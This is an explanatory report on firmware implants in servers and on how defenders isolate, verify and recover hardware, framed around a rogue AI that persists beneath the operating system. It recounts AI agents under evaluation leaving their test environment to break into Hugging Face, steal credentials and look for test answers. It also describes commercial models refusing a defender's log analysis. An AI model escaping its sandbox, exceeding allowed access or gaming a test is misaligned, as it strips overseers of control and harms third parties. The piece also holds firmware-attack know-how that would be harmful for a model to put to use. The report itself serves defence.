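Isolating a server from the network requires unplugging both its management cable and its main network cable. Many servers let the BMC share the main network port, and a BMC with no cable of its own may use that port automatically, so unplugging only the management cable may leave the BMC online. Blocking the server's ordinary traffic at a switch may not affect the management network.

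Some data centres can also cut a server's power remotely at the rack's power strip. This is a useful second method because it avoids the BMC, but the strip has its own networked controller. Moore's scan found 875 such power units on the public internet, and the Raritan products on runZero's list are power devices. An intruder could still defeat both methods, but would have to compromise the strip as well as the BMC, which is harder.

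Unplugging every power cable is the only way to turn off a single rack that an implant cannot block, because it does not depend on any of these controllers. It cuts standby power as well as main power, so the BMC stops along with the rest of the server, whatever its firmware contains. This takes longer and needs people on site, and backup batteries and generators complicate shutting down a whole building.

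When somebody plugs the server back in, the BMC immediately starts from the same flash chip as before, ahead of UEFI and any security software. If the owner suspects that chip, the server should stay unplugged until someone is ready to rewrite the chip or replace the board.

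## What AI systems have done so far

People made every implant described so far. To do the same for itself, an AI would need three separate abilities. It would have to find a firmware flaw or reuse a known one, turn it into an implant that lasts, and keep its access to a network after defenders noticed it. An AI could be good at one of these and poor at the others. There is now strong public evidence that AI models can find firmware flaws, but much less evidence on the other two abilities.

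### Finding flaws in firmware

The clearest example is CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build their UEFI firmware. AI systems at Google and Anthropic found it independently in 2026. Both companies traced the faulty calculation to April 2008, although early reports dated it to code from November 2010 and called the flaw 16 years old.

The flaw is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk. Companies often start servers this way when they set up or reinstall many at once. According to *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026), an attacker needs no password but must reach the machine while it is starting over the network, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes. Any such attacker can stop the machine from starting, but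 to run code on it, they must also know which build of the firmware it uses. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, published an advisory on 22 October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

In May, Google's firmware security team found an 18-year-old UEFI flaw. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a review system, built on Google's Gemini models, that cross-checks possible flaws, discards duplicates and tests whether the faulty code is reachable before an engineer sees the result. Google's engineers then built a working demonstration in which a laboratory machine started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was on.

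Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the flaw in early September from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix, tests for it, versions for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked all this before sending the fix to TianoCore, whose maintainers refined it and merged it on 15 October.

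At Google, the AI searched and filtered, and people showed what an attacker could do with what it found. Anthropic's model did more of the job, but most of the extra work was repair. People at both companies decided what to do with the finding, and the advisory credits one researcher from each company.

The flaw was hard to spot. According to Faisal, Anthropic says that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and testing projects had tested it with large amounts of malformed input. Researchers had also examined the same package recently, disclosing nine other flaws in it in January 2024.

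The package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as its highest-priority unmaintained package. An AI that finds an old mistake in such neglected code may do less well on code that somebody maintains. But a lot of firmware gets little attention, as Moore's 123 flaws in server controllers suggest, so this is not very reassuring.

Anthropic treats the two discoveries as a warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. Faisal writes that the two companies found it "within weeks" of each other, but the dates, May and early September, are more than three months apart, though the warning holds either way. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that EDK II's maintainers now see little benefit in keeping such findings secret, because somebody else's AI can rediscover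 them with little effort.

### How far the fix has spread

A fix to EDK II reaches a server only after the hardware maker adds it to its own firmware, tests it on each model and signs it, and the owner installs it and restarts the machine. By early December, about seven weeks after TianoCore merged the fix, ThreatRoundup's list of suppliers looked like this.

| Supplier | Status in early December 2026 |
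|---|---|
| EDK II | Fix merged on 15 October and included in the November stable release |
| Microsoft's Project Mu, a version of EDK II | Fixed on 26 October |
| HPE | Fixed firmware for several server lines, dated 11 to 13 November |
| Supermicro | Fixed firmware model by model, but only on request for many older boards |
| AMD | Refers customers to the maker of their hardware |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Stable releases unfixed or awaiting evaluation |
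| Amazon Linux | Older version fixed on 30 October, newer version unaffected |

The Linux entries matter less than they might seem to, because Linux distributions supply a copy of the firmware for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. Updating that copy does not update the physical server's own firmware.

The documentation has also lagged. Reyes (2026), in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot*, notes that TianoCore's advisory still listed the flaw as unpatched after the stable release came out, and that the release notes don't mention it. An administrator who relied on either could easily conclude there was nothing to install.

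Anthropic estimates that critical UEFI fixes take six to twelve months or more to reach machines in use. As of 2 December, ThreatRoundup had found no reports of real attacks, but it had found reports of exploit code in three public repositories. Until fixes arrive, owners can turn off network booting on machines that start from their own disks, and isolate the network they use to set up servers. Isolating it is especially worthwhile after an intrusion, when a company may be reinstalling hundreds of servers over that network while still unsure who else is on it.

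Firmware is an extreme case of a general backlog in fixing software flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models to 680 open-source projects, and it knew of fixes for 629 of them, about one in eight. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94% as real. The models had produced almost 38,000 candidates, and the company says human review limits the pace. Maintainers will eventually fix more than one in eight of the reported flaws, because some of the reports are recent. But that figure overstates how many machines are safe, since a published fix may not have reached the people who need it.

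A server's firmware probably contains flaws that a capable model could find, including some that people already know about. A rogue AI might not need to discover a new flaw, just as the makers of BlackX did not.

### From a flaw to an implant

No public case shows an AI placing a firmware implant on its own. Google's demonstration is probably the closest, but people built it. It bypassed Secure Boot during startup. Storing code in the SPI flash that runs at every later start is a further task, as is keeping that code there when the owner updates the firmware.

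Installing malware in firmware takes a lot of work. Like earlier BIOS malware, Google's demonstration depended on the exact firmware build, and a properly configured machine may block writes to the flash chip. Mistakes are also easy to notice, because a server with damaged firmware may not start, and its operator will investigate.

AI models do have some of the general skill needed to write a firmware implant. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attacks on widely used browsers and operating systems, in which an unreleased model combined several steps into a working exploit. This makes it hard to argue that an implant is too complicated for an AI to write. But anyone can download a browser and attack it repeatedly, whereas firmware is harder to practise on without the right motherboard or a good emulator,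 and a rogue AI on somebody else's server might have neither. It is unclear how much this would hold back a very capable model.

In a contained experiment with an AI-driven worm in June 2026, agents twice arranged for their copies to survive a restart, using ordinary features of the operating system. This kind of persistence is much simpler than firmware persistence and can be removed by a full reinstall, so the experiment provides no evidence about firmware.

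The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, partly because investigators can take years to find a firmware implant, as they did with CosmicStrand. If an AI had left a similar implant in a server this summer, it might still be undetected in December.

Agents have also had little reason to try. An agent that needs a few days to finish a task gains nothing from code that would survive a reinstall, and trying to write such code could ruin the machine it is using. So the lack of incidents may reflect the tasks people have given agents more than any limit on their abilities. A controlled test on a spare server would be far better evidence of whether they can do it.

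### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

There is much more evidence about how AI agents fare once defenders notice them, though most of it comes from a single incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released, could carry out cyberattacks. Both were running with fewer refusals than usual. Without human direction, the agents left their test environment and searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) presents the episode as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

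The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four days. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day, and then a day of intense activity. By then the agents had taken credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters, which are groups of servers that work together.

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and that system caught the intrusion. According to SANS, a security training organisation whose account was written by a co-author of the post-mortem, each early probe looked too minor to pass on to a person. The system flagged them because of how they fitted together. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had been moving between clusters over a weekend,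 so the old arrangement probably slowed the defenders down somewhat.

To work out what the agents had done, the responders then tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, first with leading commercial models. Those models refused because the log was full of attack commands and the providers' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this with cutting the analysis from days to hours. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, though it did not take the refusals as an argument against safety filters.

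Once it had a timeline, the team closed the agents' way in and revoked the credentials they had touched. It then began replacing other passwords and keys as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and verified that the software packages it publishes were clean. But the agents reached three partial datasets with answers to a cybersecurity test.

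Code that was probably harmless caused the most expensive part of the clean-up. The agents had scattered test material across Hugging Face's systems, and some of it looked just like a rootkit, which is malware that hides itself while keeping deep control of a machine. The responders could not reliably tell the two apart, so whenever they had doubts about a system, they rebuilt it from a clean image. In total, they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure.

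Rebuilding was sensible, since an unnecessary rebuild wastes some hours, while a missed rootkit could let an intruder back in. But this means an AI can force defenders to do much of the work that a persistent implant would require, without leaving one. The agents had also filled the logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text, so the responders could not simply check the logs to see which machines were safe. SANS concludes that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from evidence the attacker may have made up.

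### How well the agents held on

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch, using measures that security teams already use against human intruders. By 16 July, it had removed the agents' foothold from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. According to Red Sky Alliance's account of Reuters reporting, the attack began on 11 July and the companies first talked around 20 July. OpenAI disputed parts of the Reuters reporting without specifying which.

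The agents were also careless in ways that would make it harder to stay hidden. They repeated steps that had already worked, followed sophisticated attacks with pointless commands, and left behind keys they had used to encrypt files, which made some of the investigation easier. Current agents are apparently poor at telling real credentials from fake ones, so the post-mortem recommends planting fakes around a network as traps. This agrees with METR's earlier judgement that agents were weaker at stealth than at engineering.

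Hugging Face's first account, however, mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", and deliberate decoys would suggest an agent that was trying to mislead its pursuers. According to the later account from SANS, the agents produced false evidence "without meaning to". The later explanation is more convincing because SANS knew that the agents were taking a test and where the odd code came from.

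The incident is still weak evidence about an AI that is determined to stay. These agents were looking for test answers, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they put much effort into surviving a clean-up. They did have some of what they needed to survive one, including credentials for several clusters and a command system that could move itself between public services, which makes it harder to cut off by blocking an address. A more careful agent with the same access might have saved an unused password for later. Hugging Face's decision to replace credentials well beyond those it knew were stolen is a good defence against that.

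Hugging Face also could not switch the AI off, because the models were not running on its servers. On 16 July it still did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it. It could remove the agents from its own network, but only OpenAI could stop them altogether. If Reuters is right that OpenAI took about a week to find out what had happened, OpenAI did not know it had a reason to stop them until after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack. That is a problem for the view that somebody can always cut the power.

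### Whether anyone checked the firmware

Hugging Face's disclosure describes rebuilt machines, new credentials, closed entry points and clean software packages, but does not mention firmware. The accounts from SANS and The Register don't mention a firmware check either, although both discuss rootkits in some detail. So it is unclear whether the responders looked beneath the operating system.

Hugging Face may have had good reasons not to inspect the firmware. There is no sign that the agents tried to reach it. The agents collected cloud credentials, which suggests that Hugging Face runs at least partly on rented cloud servers. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually can't inspect the physical server's firmware, so the cloud provider would have to do it.

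Still, rebuilding from clean images, like any reinstall, would not have removed an implant in the SPI flash or the BMC. The successful clean-up is therefore good evidence that defenders can evict today's agents from a network's software, but almost no evidence about whether those agents could make a firmware implant. Investigators would have learned something about that ability, at least for the agents involved, by comparing the firmware of a few affected physical servers with known good copies.

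## Whether defenders can tell that a machine is clean

To compare a server's firmware with a known good copy, defenders first have to read the firmware. If they rely on the suspect server to read it, malware on the server can return a clean copy instead of the real one. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The ways around it use a record from before the malware started, equipment outside the server, or the speed of the hardware.

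### Measured boot, with a small example

Secure Boot refuses to run code without a trusted signature. Measured boot runs the code but keeps a record of it, so that another computer can judge later what the server started with. The record is in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and the process works like this:

1. The first firmware to run calculates a hash of the next piece of code. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
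2. The firmware adds the measurement to a register in the TPM, writes an entry in a log, and only then starts the code it has measured.
3. That code does the same for the next stage, and so on up to the operating system.
4. Later, a separate computer called the verifier sends the server a random number and asks for the registers.
5. The TPM signs the register values together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the TPM. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old answer.
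6. The verifier checks the signature, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the log entries with known good measurements, which usually come from the manufacturer.

Software can't set a register to a value of its choice. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM calculates the new value from the old one:

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The ‖ sign joins two values end to end, as the firmware company 3mdeb (2020) explains in a walk-through of its own boot code. Han, Shin and colleagues (2018) note in *A Bad Dream* that a register reaches a particular value again only if it receives the same measurements in the same order.

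A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the hash joins two two-digit numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, and three stages follow. The last two columns show what happens if someone alters the boot loader, changing its measurement from 27 to 85.

| Stage | Normal measurement | Register | Measurement with altered loader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
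| UEFI | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 27 | 53 | 85 | 14 |
| Kernel | 63 | 28 | 63 | 08 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 28 to 08 because the altered boot loader changed the number that went into the last step. The verifier can see from the log where the difference began. Malware in the boot loader could rewrite the log to show 27, but the verifier would then calculate 28 and find that the TPM had signed 08. The malware can't remove the 85 from the register, because UEFI recorded it before the boot loader started.

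With only 97 possible results, two different boot loaders could easily give the same value. Newer TPMs use the SHA-256 hash, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody has found two inputs that give the same one. A real TPM also has separate registers for the main firmware, add-in cards, the boot loader and the Secure Boot settings, so an update to one doesn't change every register.

Measured boot can detect code that Secure Boot accepts. BlackLotus and its 2026 imitator BlackX both relied on old boot files with genuine Microsoft signatures. If the victims had been running a verifier that compared exact measurements, it would probably have detected the unfamiliar files.

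### What the start-up record can miss

The whole record depends on the code that takes the first measurement, because nothing earlier can measure that code. If an attacker has altered this code, it can report whatever values the verifier expects. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest storing the code where nobody can change it, accepting only signed updates, or having separate hardware check it.

The TPM can also fail. It has its own firmware, and on some machines it is a program running on another controller rather than a separate chip, according to Regenscheid. Han and colleagues found that some computers mishandled the registers when waking from sleep, so an altered machine could look normal. The flaw came partly from a gap in the TPM specification, and fixing it required new firmware from each hardware maker. It matters more for laptops, since servers rarely sleep, but it shows that a valid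 TPM signature doesn't prove a machine is clean.

A verifier also needs reference values to compare the measurements with. If the manufacturer hasn't published values for a particular firmware version, the verifier can tell that the firmware has changed but not whether the change is malicious. Legitimate changes by administrators, such as adding a key, also cause mismatches. The published values are only as reliable as the manufacturer's security, since an intruder who altered the firmware before the manufacturer measured it would get the altered version onto the approved list.

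The measurements cover only the code that the main processor runs during start-up, including the expansion ROMs on cards. A network card's own microcontroller and the BMC run separate firmware, so each needs its own check. This is a serious gap on an AI server with dozens of such parts from different companies. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude machines that customers assemble from several vendors' parts from their guide because such machines need extra coordination.

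Finally, the record describes how the server started, which may differ from what it is doing now. If a server last restarted 200 days ago, the verifier can get a fresh signature today, but the boot measurements it covers are 200 days old. Linux can add measurements of programs as it launches them, but Fedorkow and colleagues treat continuous checking of memory as an unsolved research problem. An operator who suspects an agent of altering the start-up code therefore has to restart the server before measured boot can reveal the change.

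### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's firmware guidelines, SP 800-193, deal with the gap in coverage by making each device responsible for its own firmware. Regenscheid's draft sets out three principles:

- **Protection** keeps unauthorised changes out, for example by checking that each update comes from the right source.
- **Detection** finds changes that have got in anyway.
- **Recovery** restores good firmware, either after the device detects a problem or when an authorised person orders it.

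The draft applies these principles to code and to "critical data", which includes the settings a device needs to boot and stay secure, such as the rules for Secure Boot. A check that covered only code would have missed the key that BlackLotus left in the motherboard's memory. The draft also warns that malware may be able to change settings through the proper interface, leaving them valid but wrong.

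Recovery here means only restoring a device's firmware and critical data. It does not address stolen passwords, the operating system or copies of an AI on other machines.

To check its main firmware before it runs, a server needs a root of trust that starts earlier, either code inside the processor or a separate programmable chip. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* says that many customers add a separate chip because processor code protects only a limited part of the system. Such chips have limits too, since one of Binarly's attacks on Supermicro boards bypassed the root of trust. Owners generally have to choose this protection when they buy a server, and Regenscheid offers the guidelines partly to help buyers.

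### Checking from outside the machine

A technician can avoid trusting the server by unplugging it, connecting a separate reader to the SPI flash chip and copying the contents. No code on the server runs during the copy, so an implant in the chip can't change the result. The technician then compares the copy with the manufacturer's version. The two won't match exactly even on a clean machine, because the chip also stores settings and serial numbers, so someone has to separate normal differences from suspicious ones.

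This is probably the best evidence available for a single chip, but it takes a lot of work. If each server took half an hour, 100,000 servers would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. It also covers only the chips the technician can reach and read. Some firmware, such as a hard drive's, is inside a larger component and much harder to read.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* describes a different approach, in which Doku and Dinda of Northwestern University time how long a device takes to answer. The owner first restores a known snapshot that completely fills a small, fast memory. A trusted microcontroller outside the device then sends random numbers, and the device uses them to calculate a result from everything in that memory:

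result = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) × xⁱ mod p

Here vᵢ is one word of memory, sᵢ is a number derived from the random values, x is another random value, and p is a prime number. The ⊕ sign combines two numbers bit by bit. The device goes through the memory in random order 500 times.

Malware that stays in the fast memory has to displace some of the original contents. But the calculation needs those contents, so the device must fetch them from slower memory on every pass. The delays add up:

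extra time ≥ passes × displaced data ÷ speed of the slower memory

On a small ARM board with 192 KB of fast memory, a clean run took about 9.59 seconds and typically varied by 185 microseconds. Displacing one word per pass added about 4,000 microseconds, or 1,000 if the displaced word went to the fastest alternative location. Doku and Dinda tried three statistical tests, and none missed an attack. Two raised no false alarms, while the third wrongly flagged 9% of clean runs in the harder case.

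These results are promising, but each scenario had only 50 runs. A test that gives no false alarms in 50 runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 6%. The two tests with perfect scores also use cut-offs that should flag roughly 5% of clean runs, so their false-alarm rates are probably above zero.

The method also requires the owner to have physical possession of the device and timings from an identical clean one. The processor must run at a fixed speed, and every component that can write to memory must be trustworthy or turned off. The attacker may have changed any software on the device but must not have changed its hardware.

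Larger memories take much longer to verify. One pass over the board's 4 GB of main memory took about 28 minutes, and at that rate the 512 GB that a Supermicro server can hold would take around two and a half days. A server processor would be faster, and the method can save time by verifying the small memory first and then using it to check the rest. A bigger obstacle is that x86 processors, which many servers use, can interrupt the test to run firmware that outsiders can't inspect. The approach may suit BMCs better, since ASPEED's newest ones use small ARM cores, but that would need a separate demonstration.

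A device that passes the check has clean working memory, but its flash chip may still be infected. The owner can use the clean memory as a trustworthy starting point for rewriting the chip.

### When approved code is unsafe

Code can match the approved version exactly and still let an attacker in. In July 2026, ESET reported eleven examples, all flawed "shims", which are small boot loaders that let Linux and various utilities start under Secure Boot. Microsoft signs a shim once, and the shim then accepts later programs signed by its own maker, so the maker doesn't need Microsoft to sign every update.

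Most UEFI machines still accepted these old shims, including machines that had never used the products the shims came from. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) relays a description of Secure Boot as "trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years". That is fair in the sense that the attack took little skill, but an intruder still needed enough control of the machine to replace its boot files.

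ESET reported the shims on 16 February, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, nearly four months later and three weeks after the original target date. This was fairly quick for firmware. The longer delay came before anyone noticed the shims, at least one of which dates from 2013.

Revocation is also limited by storage. A typical machine has 32 KB for its list of revoked files and certificates, and a single event in 2020 used about 10 KB. Newer boot loaders carry version numbers, so one short rule can block every version up to a certain number, but this doesn't help with loaders from before the change. Public records of approved shims begin only in 2017, and according to ESET nobody can reliably say how many older shims are still trusted.

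Attestation lets owners act sooner. A company that learns of a flawed boot loader can remove it from its own list of approved measurements that day. The verifier will then flag any server that starts with that loader, though the loader can still run.

Some flaws need new firmware rather than a revocation. CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026) describes a diagnostic program, built into some firmware, that could let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. The centre began notifying manufacturers on 8 April. When it published the notice on 8 September, it listed 16 of the 22 companies as "unknown", including Dell, HPE and Supermicro. Customers of those 16 companies could not tell from the notice whether their machines had the flaw.

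### How long implants go unnoticed

Published cases suggest that finding an implant takes months to years. BlackLotus was on sale by October 2022, and ESET published its analysis in March 2023. iLOBleed had been in HPE controllers for about a year before Amnpardaz found it. CosmicStrand was in use for more than five years before Kaspersky described it, although Qihoo 360 had reported an early variant much sooner.

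These figures are probably too low, because they start from the earliest use that researchers could establish and leave out implants that nobody has found. A company that has seen nothing suspicious for three months after removing a rogue AI therefore has only weak evidence that its firmware is clean.

Defenders may have a better chance of catching an implant while it is being installed. MITRE advises them to look for firmware writes that don't match a manufacturer's update, update tools run from accounts that shouldn't be using them, and unusual restarts soon afterwards. The server should send its logs of these events to another machine as it creates them, because an intruder who controls the server can alter any logs stored on it.

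### badBIOS and the cost of false alarms

Looking harder for implants also produces more false alarms. *Meet "badBIOS," the mysterious Mac and PC malware that jumps airgaps* (Goodin, 2013) tells the story of Dragos Ruiu, a well-known security consultant. Three years before the article, a MacBook on which Ruiu had just reinstalled the operating system updated its firmware on its own. It then would not start from a CD, and it seemed to delete data and undo changes to settings.

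The Register's *Indestructible, badass rootkit BadBIOS* (2013) summarised Ruiu's claims about the malware he suspected. He said it infected several operating systems, survived rewrites of the motherboard's firmware, and passed data between disconnected computers using sound too high for people to hear. Security experts disagreed about whether it existed, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it did.

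Parts of the story were believable, since Mebromi had already shown that malware could persist in a BIOS. But if the malware could survive a firmware rewrite, then a rewrite that failed to cure the symptoms seemed to confirm the theory, when the symptoms could equally have had another cause. Computers misbehave for many ordinary reasons, and people who have just dealt with a rogue AI will be inclined to suspect it after every strange restart. They should therefore decide beforehand what result would convince them that a machine is clean. A copy of the flash chip's contents that an outside laboratory has read and matched to the manufacturer's version would be a reasonable standard for that chip.

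Even a good test can produce a lot of false alarms if a company runs it on enough machines. Suppose a company has 100,000 servers, 10 of which have an implant. Its test finds all 10, but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean servers, which is about 1,000 machines.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with an implant | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean servers | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

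The company gets about 1,010 alarms, and only about one in a hundred is real. At four hours each, investigating them all would take about 4,000 hours, or two years for one person. If the company runs the test every day and the errors are random, it gets another thousand false alarms each day, and its staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The same test is much more useful on a short list of suspects. Suppose investigators work out that the intruder had administrator rights on only 200 servers, which include all 10 infected ones. The test now flags the 10 infected servers and about 2 clean ones, and the company can replace all 12. Good records of where an agent has been may therefore help as much as a more accurate test.

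A second test with the same 1% error rate should reduce the thousand false alarms to about ten, but only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. A hash comparison is more likely to flag every server with a new firmware version, because the manufacturer hasn't published the measurements yet, than to fail at random. Repeating the comparison would flag the same servers again.

Warning signs can also be too broad. ESET chose not to publish file fingerprints for hunting attackers who used the eleven shims, because the same files came with legitimate products and could be on thousands of machines that nobody had attacked. Finding one of these files shows that a machine could be vulnerable but is poor evidence of a break-in.

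### Dormant implants and running models

A dormant implant takes up a few kilobytes in a chip that the server powers anyway, and it sends nothing over the network until it becomes active. Defenders can find it only by examining the chip or the start-up record.

A large model is far easier to notice while it runs. At 4 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would fill about 87% of the combined memory of two B300 accelerators, each of which can draw more than a kilowatt when busy. If the weights have to come from another site, the long download also shows up in network traffic. An operator can compare memory use, power and traffic with the list of authorised jobs and investigate any use those jobs don't explain.

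Power and memory readings are better at showing that hardware is busy than at identifying what it is doing. A server that should be idle but has 500 GB of accelerator memory in use needs attention, whatever that memory holds. But if a rogue agent uses a model that the company is also serving to customers, the weights are already in memory and the accelerators are already busy. The readings may then look normal, so the operator needs records of who sent each request and which tools and credentials the agent used.

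METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, which gives some support to this kind of search. But METR was assessing everything an investigation could draw on, and did not measure an error rate for power or memory readings.

The signals also appear only where the model is running. During the July intrusion, for example, a search for busy accelerators at Hugging Face would not have found the models, because they were running elsewhere.

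Operators often get a server's power use from its BMC, which may itself be compromised. A meter on the rack and traffic counts from the network switch provide separate evidence. If power use and traffic both stay low, the operator can be fairly confident that the server isn't running a large model now, but still has to check its flash chips before trusting it again.

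## Cleaning, replacing or destroying compromised hardware

An owner who can't check all of a suspect server's chips, or doubts the result, can clean the server anyway, replace it or destroy it. The best public record of this choice comes from network equipment, such as email filters and firewalls. As with a BMC, owners can't easily see what these devices are running, and ordinary security software doesn't run on them.

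### Barracuda's email gateways

Barracuda Networks sells an email gateway, a box that filters spam and malware out of a company's mail. Hackers began exploiting a flaw in it in October 2022, and Barracuda discovered them on 19 May 2023, according to *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023). Mandiant, Google's security company, helped investigate and published the report, which attributes the attacks to a group supporting the Chinese government.

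Barracuda fixed the flaw on 20 May and sent out a clean-up script the next day. The hackers altered their malware almost at once to keep their access, and from 22 to 24 May they targeted victims in at least 16 countries. On 6 June, Barracuda told customers to replace every compromised gateway immediately, whatever patches they had installed.

Barracuda could have told its customers to reinstall the software from the recovery partition, a spare copy on the gateway itself. In TechTarget's *Chinese nation-state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*, Austin Larsen of Mandiant says that the hackers were sophisticated and that Barracuda lacked "full visibility into all compromised appliances". Mandiant's reports describe malware in the gateway's software, not in a firmware chip. So Barracuda replaced the gateways because it couldn't be sure that cleaning would work, though no one had shown that it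 would fail.

Replacement also cost less than one might expect. Barracuda sent customers new gateways for free, and only about 5% of active gateways had shown signs of compromise, according to the company's statement in Krebs on Security (2023).

The hackers had prepared for victims to replace their gateways. On 30 May, a week before the replacement notice, Mandiant saw them using a new backdoor, Depthcharge. Vumetric's *Barracuda gateway attacks* (2023) says it could infect a clean replacement gateway when the victim restored a backup. Mandiant found it on only about 2.6% of the compromised gateways, but these belonged to the victims the hackers cared about most, including government bodies.

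Replacing a gateway also didn't stop hackers from using stolen passwords. Some emails stored on the old gateways contained passwords in plain text, and the hackers used them to log in to victims' webmail on the first attempt, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks*. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-2868 Total Compromise of Physical Barracuda ESG Appliances* (2023) advised owners to change every credential connected to the gateway, including private certificates, and to search for signs of intrusion back to October 2022. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) also told customers who had managed the gateway from a powerful administrator account to investigate how anyone had since used those credentials elsewhere.

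In late August, the FBI was still telling owners to isolate and replace affected gateways because hackers were still exploiting them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Mandiant had found no gateways newly compromised through the flaw after the May patch. Both statements can be true if the hackers were using gateways they had entered before the patch, which fixed the flaw but couldn't remove intruders who were already inside.

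### Cisco firewalls that stayed infected after patching

CISA faced a similar problem with Cisco's ASA firewalls. Its emergency directive *ED 25-03*, issued on 25 September 2025, told US federal civilian agencies that an advanced attacker was altering the firewalls' read-only memory. This memory could be changed despite its name, and the attacker's changes survived restarts and upgrades.

Agencies had to find every affected firewall. For ASA hardware that faced the public internet, they had to send CISA a copy of the working memory by the end of the next day. If CISA detected a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the firewall but leave it switched on, then work with CISA to remove the intruder.

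Even if a device tested clean, agencies had to disconnect it permanently by 30 September if Cisco's support for that model ended by then, because nobody would be fixing its flaws any more. An agency that couldn't do without such a device had to update it, explain why it was still needed and plan to retire it. Models with support until August 2026 could stay in use with the latest updates.

Following up on the order was harder than issuing it. Centripetal's *Urgent Advisory* relays CISA's later finding that some firewalls that agencies had reported as patched were running versions that still had the flaws.

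On 23 April 2026, CISA (2026) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an analysis of a second implant, Firestarter, a backdoor for other Cisco firewalls that survives patches and ordinary restarts. CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* reports that CISA found it on a federal agency's firewall after noticing suspicious network connections. The hackers had installed it before the agency applied the September 2025 patches. In March 2026 they used it to reinstall another implant, which gave them access to the firewall's settings and credentials. The September checks could not detect Firestarter, so agencies had to check again.

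Cisco (2026) found Firestarter in the base operating system beneath the firewall software. On Cisco's Firepower models, Secure Boot would have detected the altered read-only memory that CISA described in September, but it didn't keep Firestarter out of the operating system.

Firestarter also differs from the firmware implants described earlier because pulling out the power cord removes it. The malware saves itself when the firewall starts an orderly shutdown, and a sudden loss of power prevents this. Cisco advises against relying on this method because it can corrupt the disk, and recommends reinstalling the whole system from a fixed release instead. After a confirmed compromise, Cisco also tells owners to distrust every setting on the firewall and to create new passwords, certificates and keys.

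US authorities ordered people to unplug their firewalls anyway. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for the US government, told providers to check for signs of compromise, patch firewalls that showed none, and disconnect the devices from power by 29 April. Agencies had until 30 April, according to SecurityWeek (2026). This doesn't really conflict with Cisco's advice, because unplugging a firewall that has passed its checks is a simple precaution against a mistake in those checks, whereas a firewall with a known intruder needs a full reinstall.

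### The agency that destroyed its keyboards

The US Economic Development Administration (EDA), a Commerce Department agency with about 170 staff, made a very different mistake. On 6 December 2011, the Department of Homeland Security warned the Commerce Department of a possible malware infection, and Commerce informed EDA and one other agency. Federal News Network's *EDA's overreaction to cyber attack highlights every agency's challenge* reports that a faulty first analysis by Commerce's response team led EDA to believe that malware had infected 146 of its 250 components. The team then tried to correct the number to two, but EDA didn't understand the correction. Nobody realised there had been a misunderstanding until auditors pieced the story together a year later.

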